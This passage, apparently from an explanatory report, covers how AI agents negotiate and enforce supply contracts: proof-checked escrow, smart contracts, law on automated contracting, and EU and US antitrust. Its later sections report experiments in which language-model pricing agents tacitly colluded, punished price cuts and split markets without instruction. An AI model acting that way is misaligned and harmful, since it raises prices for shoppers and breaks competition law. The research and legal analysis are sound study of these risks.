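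ARIA would use secure hardware for low-stakes dealings now, since it is already practical, though its guarantees are weaker than those of advanced cryptography. It would reserve advanced cryptography for high-stakes dealings that need little computation or can tolerate delay. The program focuses on coordination and leaves the AI industry to make agents more capable and more faithful to their users. This division makes sense for checking credentials, but even a perfectly secure negotiation can end in a bad price if the agent misunderstands what its firm wants.

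The program has nearly £50 million. ARIA has funded a first group of projects and accepts further proposals on a rolling basis for open-source tools and basic research, including three research centers. It had planned to launch a test arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

The arena will be a physical site in the UK where agents run organizations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA will reward some teams for running successful organizations and others for finding and demonstrating weaknesses, from a prize pool of several million pounds. An initial specification is already public. Attackers competing for prize money may find faults that a company testing its own agent would miss. A competition is less likely to reveal failures that develop slowly, such as a factory letting its standards slip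 while its certificate is still valid.

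## Making an agreement binding in software and in law

A supplier can prove today that it has 500 units of spare capacity and sell that capacity to another buyer tomorrow. The retailer therefore also needs a reason to expect the supplier to keep the agreement its agent made.

An agent's own promise is worth little because the agent has no money to pay damages, and its firm can change its instructions or replace its model at any time. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) adds that even if the law gave agents obligations, an agent might not care about breaking them. A promise becomes valuable if the agent's firm would lose money by breaking it, or if software prevents the firm from breaking it.

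### How commitment rescues a deal

Suppose the supplier wants 1,800 in advance for the 40 units. The retailer earns 600 if the goods arrive and loses 1,800 if the supplier keeps the money and sends nothing. It could instead earn 400 by buying at the ordinary wholesale price. If p is the chance of delivery, paying in advance is worthwhile only if:

600p − 1,800(1 − p) ≥ 400

This requires p to be at least 92%. A retailer that is 85% sure of the supplier should refuse, although both firms would gain if the deal went through. A neutral party could hold the 1,800 in escrow and return it if the goods don't arrive. The retailer would then need to be only 67% sure. If the supplier also puts up a deposit of 400, which goes to the retailer if delivery fails, the retailer can't do worse than it would at the wholesale price.

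Simulated agents respond to commitments in much the same way. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), programs that learned by trial and error started exchanging goods only once they could sign contracts. When two of them offered identical contracts, the simulation forced both to take the promised actions.

*CoopEval* (2026) tested language models in social dilemmas, where each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if everyone cooperates. In the contract version, each agent proposed payments that depended on the players' actions, and the agents voted on the proposals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the average scores across four games. A score near zero means almost nobody cooperated.

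| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Players see each other's recent conduct | 0.321 |
| Players also see the conduct of earlier partners | 0.227 |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 0.587 |
| A mediator can act for the players | 0.695 |
| Binding contracts | 0.801 |

Contracts did best in these games, and information about past conduct helped least. But enforcement in the games was perfect and free, whereas enforcing a parts order is imperfect and costs money.

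### A parts order with proofs attached

In October 2026, Ciliberto and colleagues proposed a way for software to enforce an agreement while an agent carries it out. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action cannot break the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct.

Their example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a family's trip within a budget of 2,000 euros and earns 300 euros when it finishes. The same method could govern an order for 40 parts, with the supplier's agent arranging freight at the retailer's expense. The contract would contain:

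- A price cap of 2,000, made up of 1,800 for the parts and at most 200 for freight and fees.
- A rule that the retailer's technical drawings may go only to the approved factory.
- A goal, which is that the carrier's record shows 40 parts delivered and an agreed inspector has passed them.
- A delivery date six weeks away, after which the retailer gets its 1,800 back.

The order would proceed in five steps:

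1. Both firms use trusted hardware to check that the Airlock is running software they have examined, and they sign the contract in a precise formal language.
2. The retailer places 1,800 with the Airlock, which starts the contract only if the money is there and enough time remains.
3. The supplier's agent, which runs inside the Airlock and can act only through approved tools, requests an action and attaches a proof.
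4. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove. It then either performs the action or returns the reason for refusing.
5. When the agent proves that the goal has been met, the Airlock pays the supplier without asking the retailer. If time runs out first, it refunds the retailer.

A "state" here is a description of everything the contract covers, such as the amount committed to freight. Let v be what the agent can see. C(s) means that state s obeys the contract, and D(s, s′) means that the action could lead from state s to state s′, even briefly. The agent must prove that for all states s and s′:

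If View(s) = v, C(s) and D(s, s′), then C(s′)

The action must be safe in every situation that fits what the agent can see, whatever happens next. The agent must also prove that the tool's description allows at least one outcome, because otherwise an action that the description doesn't cover would pass automatically.

| The supplier's agent requests | Result |
|---|---|
| Freight for 140, including all fees | The booking goes through, leaving 60 |
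| Insurance for 50 plus a fee of up to 20 | Refused, because freight costs could reach 210 |
| Sending the drawings to an address found in an email | Refused, because only the approved factory may receive them |
| Payment before the parts arrive | Refused, because the goal has not been met |
| Payment after delivery and a passed inspection | The supplier receives 1,800 |

The Airlock refuses the insurance even if the fee would have turned out to be 5, because the agent can't rule out a fee of 20. It also blocks the email address and, unlike a filter, doesn't need to recognize a hidden instruction to do so. The agent can still look for cheaper insurance, and the firms don't need to set a separate limit for each payment.

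The agent must find a proof that the action is safe, which is much harder than checking one. Since prices may change while the agent works, the proof must show that the action will still be safe after a stated number of the Airlock's routine checks, and it expires after that.

### What the proofs guarantee and what they assume

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the following holds for every agent, including a hostile one:

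- The contract's protections hold at every moment from its start until it closes.
- If the supplier gets paid, the goal had been met when the payment began.
- If the Airlock ends the contract early, it has found one of the agreed reasons for doing so.
- If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then.

They also checked the mathematics with Lean, a program for verifying proofs. The guarantees depend on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's honesty or skill:

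| Assumption | How it could fail for the parts order |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only correct proofs | The checker has a bug |
| Each tool's description covers everything the tool can do | The carrier adds a fuel surcharge that nobody included |
| The Airlock's own routine obeys the contract | It starts the contract before the escrow arrives |
| The Airlock runs as designed | Somebody tampers with the server |
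| The records match the world | The carrier records a delivery to the wrong warehouse |
| The rules express what the firms want | The parts pass inspection but don't fit the retailer's machine |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent also has the password to the carrier's website |

For physical goods, the match between the records and the world is probably the weakest of these. Software can limit its own payments, but its only information about a warehouse comes from a person or a sensor.

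*Proof-Carrying Contracts* covers one agent under one contract. The retailer's agent may have duties too, such as supplying drawings by a certain date, and a full supply deal would need rules for both agents. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't tested the system in practice, so nobody knows how often agents would find their proofs in time or what this would cost. An Airlock that refused every request would never break the contract's rules, so a useful test must count completed orders as well as violations.

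### Who confirms that the work is done

Escrow protects the supplier from a hold-up. With 1,800 already set aside, the retailer can't reopen the price once the goods are made. But it could refuse to unload the truck, or delay the inspection until the deadline passes and it gets the money back. The firms can prevent this by appointing an independent inspector, or by treating three days of silence after delivery as acceptance.

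In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in existing systems for paying agents. They checked whether 12 systems and standards limit payment for work that doesn't meet the terms. None did so fully, seven did under extra conditions, and five did not. AP2, for example, authorizes a payment without checking the work. In two designs that use escrow, an evaluator who refuses to answer can leave an honest supplier with no established way to get paid.

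Many orders also depend on more than one contract. If the retailer commits to buying the parts before it has booked a truck, the only carrier on the route can raise its price from 140 to 500, which is known as a hold-up. Duffie and Wang, in *Smart Contracting in Network Markets*, propose linking the contracts so that each becomes binding only if every firm accepts its terms. In their model, this eliminates the hold-up. However, a single refusal then prevents all the contracts from taking effect. If five firms each have an independent 90% chance of accepting, all five accept only 59% of the time.

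### Agents that write their own contracts

Agents could also negotiate an agreement themselves, write it as a smart contract (a program that carries out the agreement automatically), and deploy it on a blockchain. The researcher Samuele Marro describes this approach in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* and expects it to make automated supply chains practical by reducing the cost of negotiation.

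The numbers come from *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), which Marro co-wrote. Its experiments ran in a closed test environment, not on a blockchain. Agents discussed a contract and voted on it, and a separate coding agent translated it into a Python program that the environment enforced. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, played 27,000 one-round games and 900 longer ones.

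In one game, each player chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to put in. Contracts could depend on cooperation but not on effort, which nobody could observe. The table shows average efficiency, where 100% is the best combined result for the two players.

| Instructions to the agents | No contract | Written contract, not enforced | Contract enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
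| Neither instruction | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximize the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The top row is closest to the situation of rival firms' agents, and it is the only row in which enforcement clearly helped, though results varied widely between models. With an unenforced contract, four of the five models scored zero, so the 10.4% average comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini. With enforced code, scores ranged from 0.7% for GPT-4o to 60.7% for Gemma 4 31B. Agents without a contract also couldn't talk to each other, so some of the improvement from written contracts may come from conversation.

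When code enforced their contracts, the self-interested agents cooperated 82% of the time, but they often withheld effort. Similarly, a supplier could deliver 40 parts on time but give the work to its least careful staff. In a simpler version without hidden effort, self-interested agents with enforced contracts came within 16 points of agents working for the group, a difference that could be due to chance.

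Enforcing bad terms can also do harm. In a longer game, agents sharing a fishing pond wrote contracts to limit the catch. When the contracts were enforced, the agents set the limits far too low, and efficiency was 65%, compared with 84% without a contract. The pond did last longer, for 8.3 months on average instead of 6.2. When a contract was clearly wasteful, the agents renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. A supply contract with an overcautious limit on order sizes could waste surplus in the same way for years.

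Huang and colleagues conclude that agents should give weight to others' welfare as well as their own. A firm would have to limit that weight carefully. An agent that only maximized the two firms' total profit would have no preference between the retailer paying 1,600 and paying 2,000, so a selfish counterpart could take the whole gain. The games avoided this problem because the best outcome for the group was also fair to each player.

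Firms in unequal positions, such as a large retailer and a small parts maker, may have further trouble. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested contracts ranging from ordinary language to code, and agents performed poorly when the players' positions were unequal.

The program may also differ from what the agents agreed. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, although they thought models seemed good at translating agreements into code. Mistakes in contract code can be expensive. *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (Schneier, 2025) discusses a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For routine orders, it is safer for people to review one template and let agents fill in the quantity, price and date. Ciliberto and colleagues also suggest a "formalizer" agent that looks for outcomes that obey the draft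 but that neither firm would want, such as 40 brackets and 40 bolts that don't fit together.

### Does a structured protocol beat free conversation?

Software can also enforce rules during the negotiation. Albayaydh and Zhao propose adding a layer of such rules to Agent2Agent. Each message would have a type, such as offer, acceptance or exit, and fixed fields for its contents. Their message-checking program would return any message that broke a firm rule, such as an offer made after the deadline. If a message was only suspicious, such as an offer worse for its sender than the previous one, the program would deliver it with a warning.

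One paper reports that structured negotiation works better than free conversation. In its test, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B between them. One agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each takes the good it prefers, the total value is 400. Splitting both goods equally gives 300, an efficiency of 75%. The figures for efficiency and spread cover only completed deals.

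| Model | Format | Agreements in 30 runs | Efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 27 | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 30 | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured and checked | 30 | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 28 | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 30 | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured and checked | 30 | 82.8% | 5.8 |

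The evidence that structure leads to more agreements is weak. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations in which Llama 3.1 had apparently failed and found that two had ended in agreement, which the scoring program had missed. The corrected comparison is therefore about 29 agreements against 30. For Llama 4 Scout, the difference between 28 and 30 could easily be due to chance.

Structure clearly improved the deals for only one of the two models. Llama 4 Scout's efficiency rose by 7 points, more than chance would normally produce, but Llama 3.1's stayed close to what an equal split would achieve. Checking messages improved consistency mostly for Llama 3.1. Both models are small, older and from one developer, so stronger agents may benefit less or in other ways. A three-party task succeeded only once in 24 attempts, all of which used the same strict message format.

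A better argument for structure is that it leaves no doubt about what the agents agreed. In the third failed conversation, an agent ended a counteroffer with "ACCEPT". With fixed message types, the program would have sent this message back. Without them, two firms could end up arguing over whether they had a contract.

### Trucks, defects and changed circumstances

Even a clear contract in perfect code can produce a bad result when it involves physical goods. Suppose the truck arrives an hour after the six weeks end. The Airlock has already returned the 1,800, so the retailer has both the parts and the money. Software can handle many such cases if the firms plan for them, but a person still has to settle some questions.

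| Problem | What the firms can write into the software | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The truck is late | Deduct 30 from the payment for each day of delay | Whether the supplier, the carrier or the retailer caused the delay |
| Three of the 40 parts are cracked | Pay for 37 parts, which comes to 1,665 | Whether the cracks appeared in the factory or on the road |
| The terms are ambiguous | Define "delivery" as a scan at the retailer's gate | What the firms meant by "suitable packaging" |
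| The price of steel doubles | Tie the payment to a published steel price | Whether a sudden export ban excuses the supplier |

Proof-Carrying Contracts can include an "expert" for questions of judgment. The expert is a procedure chosen in advance, such as running a particular model with a particular prompt or asking a human inspector, and its verdict counts as true for the contract. The verdict may still be wrong, for example if a supplier photographs cracked parts from their good side. Firms can reduce this risk by fixing which evidence the expert sees and by limiting repeated requests for a better verdict.

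Huang and colleagues prove more generally that when a contract can't distinguish between situations that call for different actions, and self-interested parties would not choose the best joint action in some of them, no payment rule can recover the whole loss. Suppose the software records only that a truck is late. If a storm has closed the road, the best joint action may be to wait. If the supplier has sold the parts to someone else, it may be to cancel and charge a penalty. A contract based only on that record must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong in at least one.

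This result assumes that the contract can't distinguish the cases and that the parties' incentives fail in some of them, so it doesn't show how large the loss would be in practice. The firms can often reduce the loss by adding a source of evidence, such as official records of road closures. They can't do this for events they didn't think of, so they also need someone with the authority to suspend the program or change its outcome.

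### When an agent's acceptance binds its firm

A contract written in code is still subject to the law. The Law Commission, which advises the British government on legal reform, concluded in 2021 that the existing law of England and Wales can support smart legal contracts. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the Commission also identified open questions about how such contracts form, how courts should interpret them and what remedies apply. The paper distinguishes these contracts from the rule files that companies already give their agents, which configure software but have no legal effect.

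An AI agent is generally not a legal person, so it can't be a party to a contract or pay for breaking one. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed this in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Firms can agree on a procedure for attributing automated messages. If they haven't, the law attributes each message to whoever uses the system to send it.

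An acceptance by the retailer's agent would normally bind the retailer, even if the agent ignored a private limit. Courts have long treated human staff similarly. If a purchasing manager appears to have authority, a secret instruction not to spend more than 1,500 usually doesn't release the company from a contract for 1,800. A limit shown in a signed credential protects the retailer better than a private one, because the supplier can't claim to have relied on authority that the credential excluded.

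Firms can settle much of this in a framework agreement before their agents start to negotiate. It should specify which message counts as acceptance, which company's clock applies and what happens if the code and the written terms conflict. In a Ricardian contract, introduced by Ian Grigg in 1996, one document combines legal prose with machine-readable terms. Huang and colleagues drew on this approach, in which courts decide appeals from the written text. In June 2026, two companies announced that incorporated AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out such a contract, according to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian Contract*. This shows that the format can work when nothing goes wrong, but not what a court would do in a dispute.

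Agents that draft original terms may face another obstacle in the United States. *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, from the US think tank AEI, points out that every state prohibits non-lawyers from drafting legal documents for others. This is another reason to have lawyers prepare a template and let agents fill it in.

### Obvious mistakes and who pays for them

The best-known court case about a mistake in trades between computer programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2017, a fault cut Quoine's trading program off from outside prices, and B2C2's program sold ether to other customers at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

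Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake because the price was so absurd. Under Singapore law, this depended on whether B2C2 knew of the mistake, but no person at B2C2 was watching when the trades happened. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. The programmer had set the extreme price as a fallback for when market data was missing, not to exploit a known error, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for canceling them. One judge dissented and would have let Quoine cancel the trades.

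This reasoning suits a program that follows fixed rules, since its programmer has in effect chosen its responses in advance. A language model's offers are much harder to trace to anyone's decision. Suppose a supplier's agent offers 40 units for a total of 45 because it confused the unit price with the total. The retailer's agent writes in its private reasoning that this must be an error, and then accepts. A court would have to decide whether to treat that text as the retailer's knowledge. If it did, the retailer could lose its claim to the goods at that price because of its own records.

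Under the UNCITRAL text, by contrast, unless the parties agree otherwise, one firm can't rely on an action by the other's system if the other firm could not reasonably have expected the action and the first firm knew or should have known this. A retailer that normally pays 1,800 should realize that a price of 45 is a mistake. But if the retailer's agent agrees to pay 2,100, the supplier has no way to tell that this is 100 more than the retailer can sensibly afford, so the retailer would probably have to pay.

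The cost of an undetectable error therefore falls first on the firm whose agent made it. Whether that firm can recover the money from its software vendor depends on their contract. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties list every remaining assumption before they sign, name who is responsible for each one, and agree on what to do if it fails. For the parts order, the carrier might be responsible for false delivery records and the Airlock's operator for a compromised server. The list is useful only if the companies it names can pay, so the firms may also need deposits or insurance.

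### Cancellation windows, logs and arbitration

A cancellation window gives firms time to find errors that their automatic checks missed, but an unrestricted one also weakens the commitment. Suppose either firm can cancel within 24 hours for any reason. If another supplier offers the retailer the same goods for 1,700 that evening, the retailer can cancel and save 100, even though the first supplier has already reserved its factory for the order. The firms can remove this temptation by charging a cancellation fee of more than 100, or by allowing free cancellation only for listed errors such as a wrong unit or a misplaced decimal point.

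The window should end before the supplier buys materials. In a contract that uses the Airlock, it fits conveniently between the signatures and the start, because the contract can remain pending then. Once the Airlock has released the escrow, a firm that discovers an error has to ask for its money back.

Good records make disputes easier to settle. The Airlock logs its readings and every accepted request with its proof. Both firms can read this log, but neither can rewrite it. Outside such a system, each firm should keep the signed offers and acceptances, the version of the model and prompt, and the figures its checks used. AEI expresses doubt that data logs or an agent's explanations would meet legal standards of proof, and notes that unpredictable behavior makes it hard to tell a deliberate breach from an accident. A log that both firms signed at the time should be more persuasive than one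 that either firm produces afterwards, but it can establish only what the agents agreed, not the condition of the parts when they left the factory.

The firms should store private instructions separately from this common log. Otherwise a dispute over one late delivery could reveal the retailer's limit of 2,000 to a supplier it will negotiate with again next month. Separate storage doesn't guarantee secrecy, because a court may order a firm to disclose its instructions if they bear on the case.

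Arbitration, in which the parties appoint a private judge and agree to accept the decision, suits firms with secrets because the hearing usually isn't public. An international treaty also makes the decisions enforceable in most countries, which helps when the supplier and retailer are in different ones. The framework agreement should name the arbitrator or the method of choosing one, and the escrow software should hold any disputed money until the arbitrator decides.

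For an order of 1,800, a human arbitrator could cost more than the goods. AI evaluators would be cheaper, but Sun and colleagues warn that they may make the same errors. If three evaluators are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong in 2.8% of cases when their errors are independent and in 10% when they always fail together. The firms could use AI evaluators for small claims and allow an appeal to a person, with the loser paying for the appeal. Splitting every disputed amount would be cheaper still, but it would reward a firm for disputing every invoice.

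## When a deal that benefits its parties harms others

An agreement can benefit every participant and still do more harm than good. A contract between the retailer and the supplier may cause a shopper to pay too much, shut out a manufacturer, or require a factory worker to work nights to meet its delivery date. An arbitrator can settle a dispute between the two firms, but the others affected by the contract have no say in it. Walk-away values and profit checks also leave out these harms because they measure only the outcomes for the firms that sign.

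### Two agreements that lead to the same price

When the supplier and the retailer set prices separately, they sell 20 units to the public at 80 each. Under their joint plan, they remove the double mark-up and sell 40 units at 60 each, which helps shoppers as well as both firms.

Suppose a year later the supplier opens its own shop, and the retailer finds another factory that makes the same product for 20 a unit. The two firms now compete for the same shoppers, and competition holds the price at 50. Their agents then agree that each firm will sell 20 units instead of 25, and the price rises to 60. In the table, shoppers' gain is the total difference between the most they would have paid and what they paid.

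| Situation | Shelf price | Units sold | Firms' total profit | Shoppers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pricing | 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Joint plan | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Competing shops | 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Competing shops that agree to sell less | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

Both agreements lead to a price of 60 because that price maximizes the firms' total profit. The joint plan adds 400 to their profit and 600 to shoppers' gain. The agreement to sell less adds 100 to their profit and reduces shoppers' gain by 450. An agent that only compares its firm's profit with the walk-away value would accept either one. Telling them apart requires knowing how much the firms would have sold without the deal.

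Firms can also gain by shutting out a competitor. Suppose a new manufacturer would save the retailer 100 a season and cost the existing supplier 300 in lost profit. The supplier can pay the retailer 200 a season to turn the newcomer away. The retailer and the supplier are each 100 better off, but the newcomer loses the business and shoppers lose a cheaper product. Workers can also lose if two manufacturers' agents agree that neither firm will hire the other's staff.

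### How rivals' agents could stop competing

Agents could come to hold prices up in three ways:

- They agree to. One supplier's agent writes to another's that it will stay at 60 if the other does.
- They learn to. Each agent finds that its price cuts provoke cuts by the other and stops making them, without any message between them. Economists call this tacit collusion.
- They share a vendor. Two suppliers hire agents from the same software company, which uses each supplier's confidential data to advise the other.

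In each case, undercutting has to be unprofitable, or one firm will take the other's customers. A simple market that researchers often use shows when this is so. Two firms sell slightly different products that cost 1 to make, and firm 1's sales are:

Units sold = 100 × A₁/(A₁ + A₂ + 1), where A = e^(4 × (2 − price)) for each firm

| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
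|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

Firm 1 gains 7.5 in the period when it undercuts. If firm 2 then returns to the competitive price permanently, firm 1 loses 11.4 in every later period. Firm 1 earns more by keeping the price high if next period's money is worth at least 0.4 times as much as this period's. A supplier can have the same kind of incentive to stay honest with a regular customer. Long relationships and good memories therefore help cartels as well as trading partners.

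### Pricing experiments with learning programs and language models

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues tested this market with Q-learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Without being told to, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a price cut for several periods, less severely each time. But such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so many economists doubted that firms would use them.

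In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used GPT-4, which removed the need to train the agents. Two agents each set one firm's price for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and wrote notes for its next turn. It didn't know the demand formula, couldn't send messages, and had no indication that its competitor was a program. Its main instruction was to maximize long-run profit.

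The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. In one, they told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged it to explore, even aggressively, and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. A sales manager could write either prompt without thinking of collusion. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the prompt about profitability led to much higher ones, with total profits close to a monopolist's and some prices above the monopoly level.

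The agents may have set high prices to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their notes mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a warning against price wars and reran the simulation from an early period. The agent then set a substantially higher price.

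GPT-5.2 produced similar results, as did versions of the experiment with random noise, unequal demand or different kinds of pricing agents. Fish and colleagues also found similar behavior in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. This is relevant to purchasing because suppliers often bid for contracts.

Agents can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models acting as firms sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. They divided the markets between them without being told to and without any way to communicate. Two parts makers could do the same if one sold only bolts and the other only brackets.

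*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated market where buyers and sellers could post offers at any time. Sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. The effect of messaging is worrying for negotiating agents because they have to exchange messages with other firms.

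Small changes in instructions can also lower prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient agents running on a closed commercial model priced 57% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt forbade collusion, patient agents priced 29% below the competitive level. Impatient agents on the closed model priced about that low without the prohibition. An instruction not to collude may therefore protect customers, but it can also leave the firm earning less than it would under ordinary competition. Pairing a large model with a smaller one did not prevent collusion. In some cases, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

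### How well the experiments match real markets

High prices alone don't show that agents are colluding, because two agents that are bad at finding the most profitable price may also charge too much. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how each firm would react if the other undercut it. Earlier studies mostly inferred whether firms would punish undercutting from how one firm's prices followed the other's, or from what the agents wrote. The difference matters to customers because a better competitor can take sales from incompetent agents, but a cartel would cut its prices to drive that competitor out.

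The simulated market also makes collusion easier than many supply markets do. Each firm sees the other's price in every period, and customers can only buy more or less. In a real supply market, a large retailer can negotiate a secret discount, threaten to move its orders, or help a new supplier get started. If the other suppliers never learn of the discount, they can't punish it. The memory chip market is closer to the simulation in having only a few large makers. Suppliers that bid against each other repeatedly can also see who keeps winning.

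There is little evidence from real companies. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that most studies of agents' market conduct use simulations and few observe agents trading in a live market. Fish and colleagues cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than others, but better estimates of demand, rather than collusion, could explain this. They also cite a study in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut competitors and earned less. More capable agents may therefore compete less fiercely for the same reason that capable managers do.

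### What EU law allows between firms that trade and compete

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate without reaching an agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, each firm must decide its own conduct. It may watch and respond to its competitors' public prices, but contact between competitors that reveals their plans can be illegal. It's no defense that the firms involved all benefited.

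An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it creates real efficiencies, gives customers enough of the gain, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. The Commission gives the example of two makers of medical products that bid jointly for hospital contracts. They had already bid separately and lost, partly because neither offered a wide enough range. Together they could offer lower prices and more products, and at least two other bidders remained, so the joint bid would probably be lawful.

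Under EU rules, the treatment of information depends on who exchanges it and why. A supplier and its customer may generally share what they need to carry out their contract. If the supplier also sells to the public, any other information they share needs a separate assessment. The table applies these rules to some messages that agents might send.

| Exchange | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The retailer tells its supplier how many units it expects to order | Normally lawful if the supply contract requires it |
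| The retailer tells a supplier with its own shop what it will charge shoppers next month | Risky, because the supplier rarely needs this to deliver the goods |
| Two rival suppliers compare demand forecasts or spare capacity | A serious violation in most cases |
| The supplier's agent tells one retailer about another's plans | Possibly an indirect exchange between the retailers |
| Two suppliers each follow the other's public prices | Lawful if each decides alone |
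| Suppliers use a shared tool with a rule to charge 5% above the lowest price | Probably unlawful, even without an explicit agreement |

The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) confirms that authorities have treated exchanges of demand forecasts and production capacity as restrictions "by object", the most serious kind, for which an authority doesn't have to prove that prices rose. Yet a buyer and its supplier should often share this information to avoid waste. An agent's mandate must therefore specify which firm may receive a forecast and for what purpose. An instruction to "share forecasts with partners" is too broad when some partners are also rivals.

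An agent can get its firm into legal trouble just by receiving a message, and a single exchange may be enough. If a rival's agent reveals the rival's planned price, EU law presumes that the receiving firm will use the information unless the firm clearly rejects it or reports it to the authorities. The firm should have its agent reply that it doesn't want such information, stop the conversation and alert a lawyer. The firm should also keep the message away from its pricing systems, since a refusal would achieve little if the agent kept the price in its memory.

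The Commission treats an algorithm like an employee working under the firm's control, so companies can't blame their software. Daniel Glad, a US antitrust official quoted by Fish and colleagues, made a similar point in 2026: "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Firms are much harder to prosecute when their agents learn separately not to undercut each other. According to the European Union, parallel conduct can prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation, and here there is one, which is that each agent learned on its own that price wars are dangerous. Customers could therefore pay cartel prices even though the firms made no unlawful agreement. Cases involving shared software are easier to prosecute because the firms give information to a common intermediary. In 2026, the Commission was investigating such intermediaries, including automated pricing software.

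### RealPage and shared pricing software

The leading US cases concern apartment rents. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage used competing landlords' confidential data, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, to advise each of them. Some features also favored increases, since recommendations could exceed a ceiling calculated from competitors' rents but could not fall below a similar floor.

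According to ProPublica, prosecutors said one landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting RealPage's software. RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. One landlord's increase can't settle whether the software raised rents, because rents may have been rising elsewhere too.

The government sued RealPage in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). WSOC-TV notes that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. The table shows the main terms and how a vendor of negotiating agents might apply the same ideas.

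| RealPage settlement | Possible rule for negotiating agents |
|---|---|
| Live recommendations use the landlord's own data or public data, with narrow exceptions | An agent never uses another client's confidential data during a negotiation |
| Confidential training data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases | The vendor trains only on contracts that have ended |
| Existing models can't use areas smaller than a state | The vendor removes details that identify a local market or customer |
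| Landlords set their own limits, and price cuts can be as large as increases | Each firm sets its agent's limits, with no built-in preference for higher prices |
| A monitor checks compliance, and officials can inspect the code | An outside auditor can test the agent and its data sources |

Separate lawsuits by renters ended in settlements worth $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants deny wrongdoing. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in November that the court had approved the settlements. Neither these settlements nor the government's deal established whether the software broke the law.

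Other cases continue. In September 2026, a group of states argued that the federal settlement did not end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia is also suing RealPage and several landlords, but a judge has canceled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

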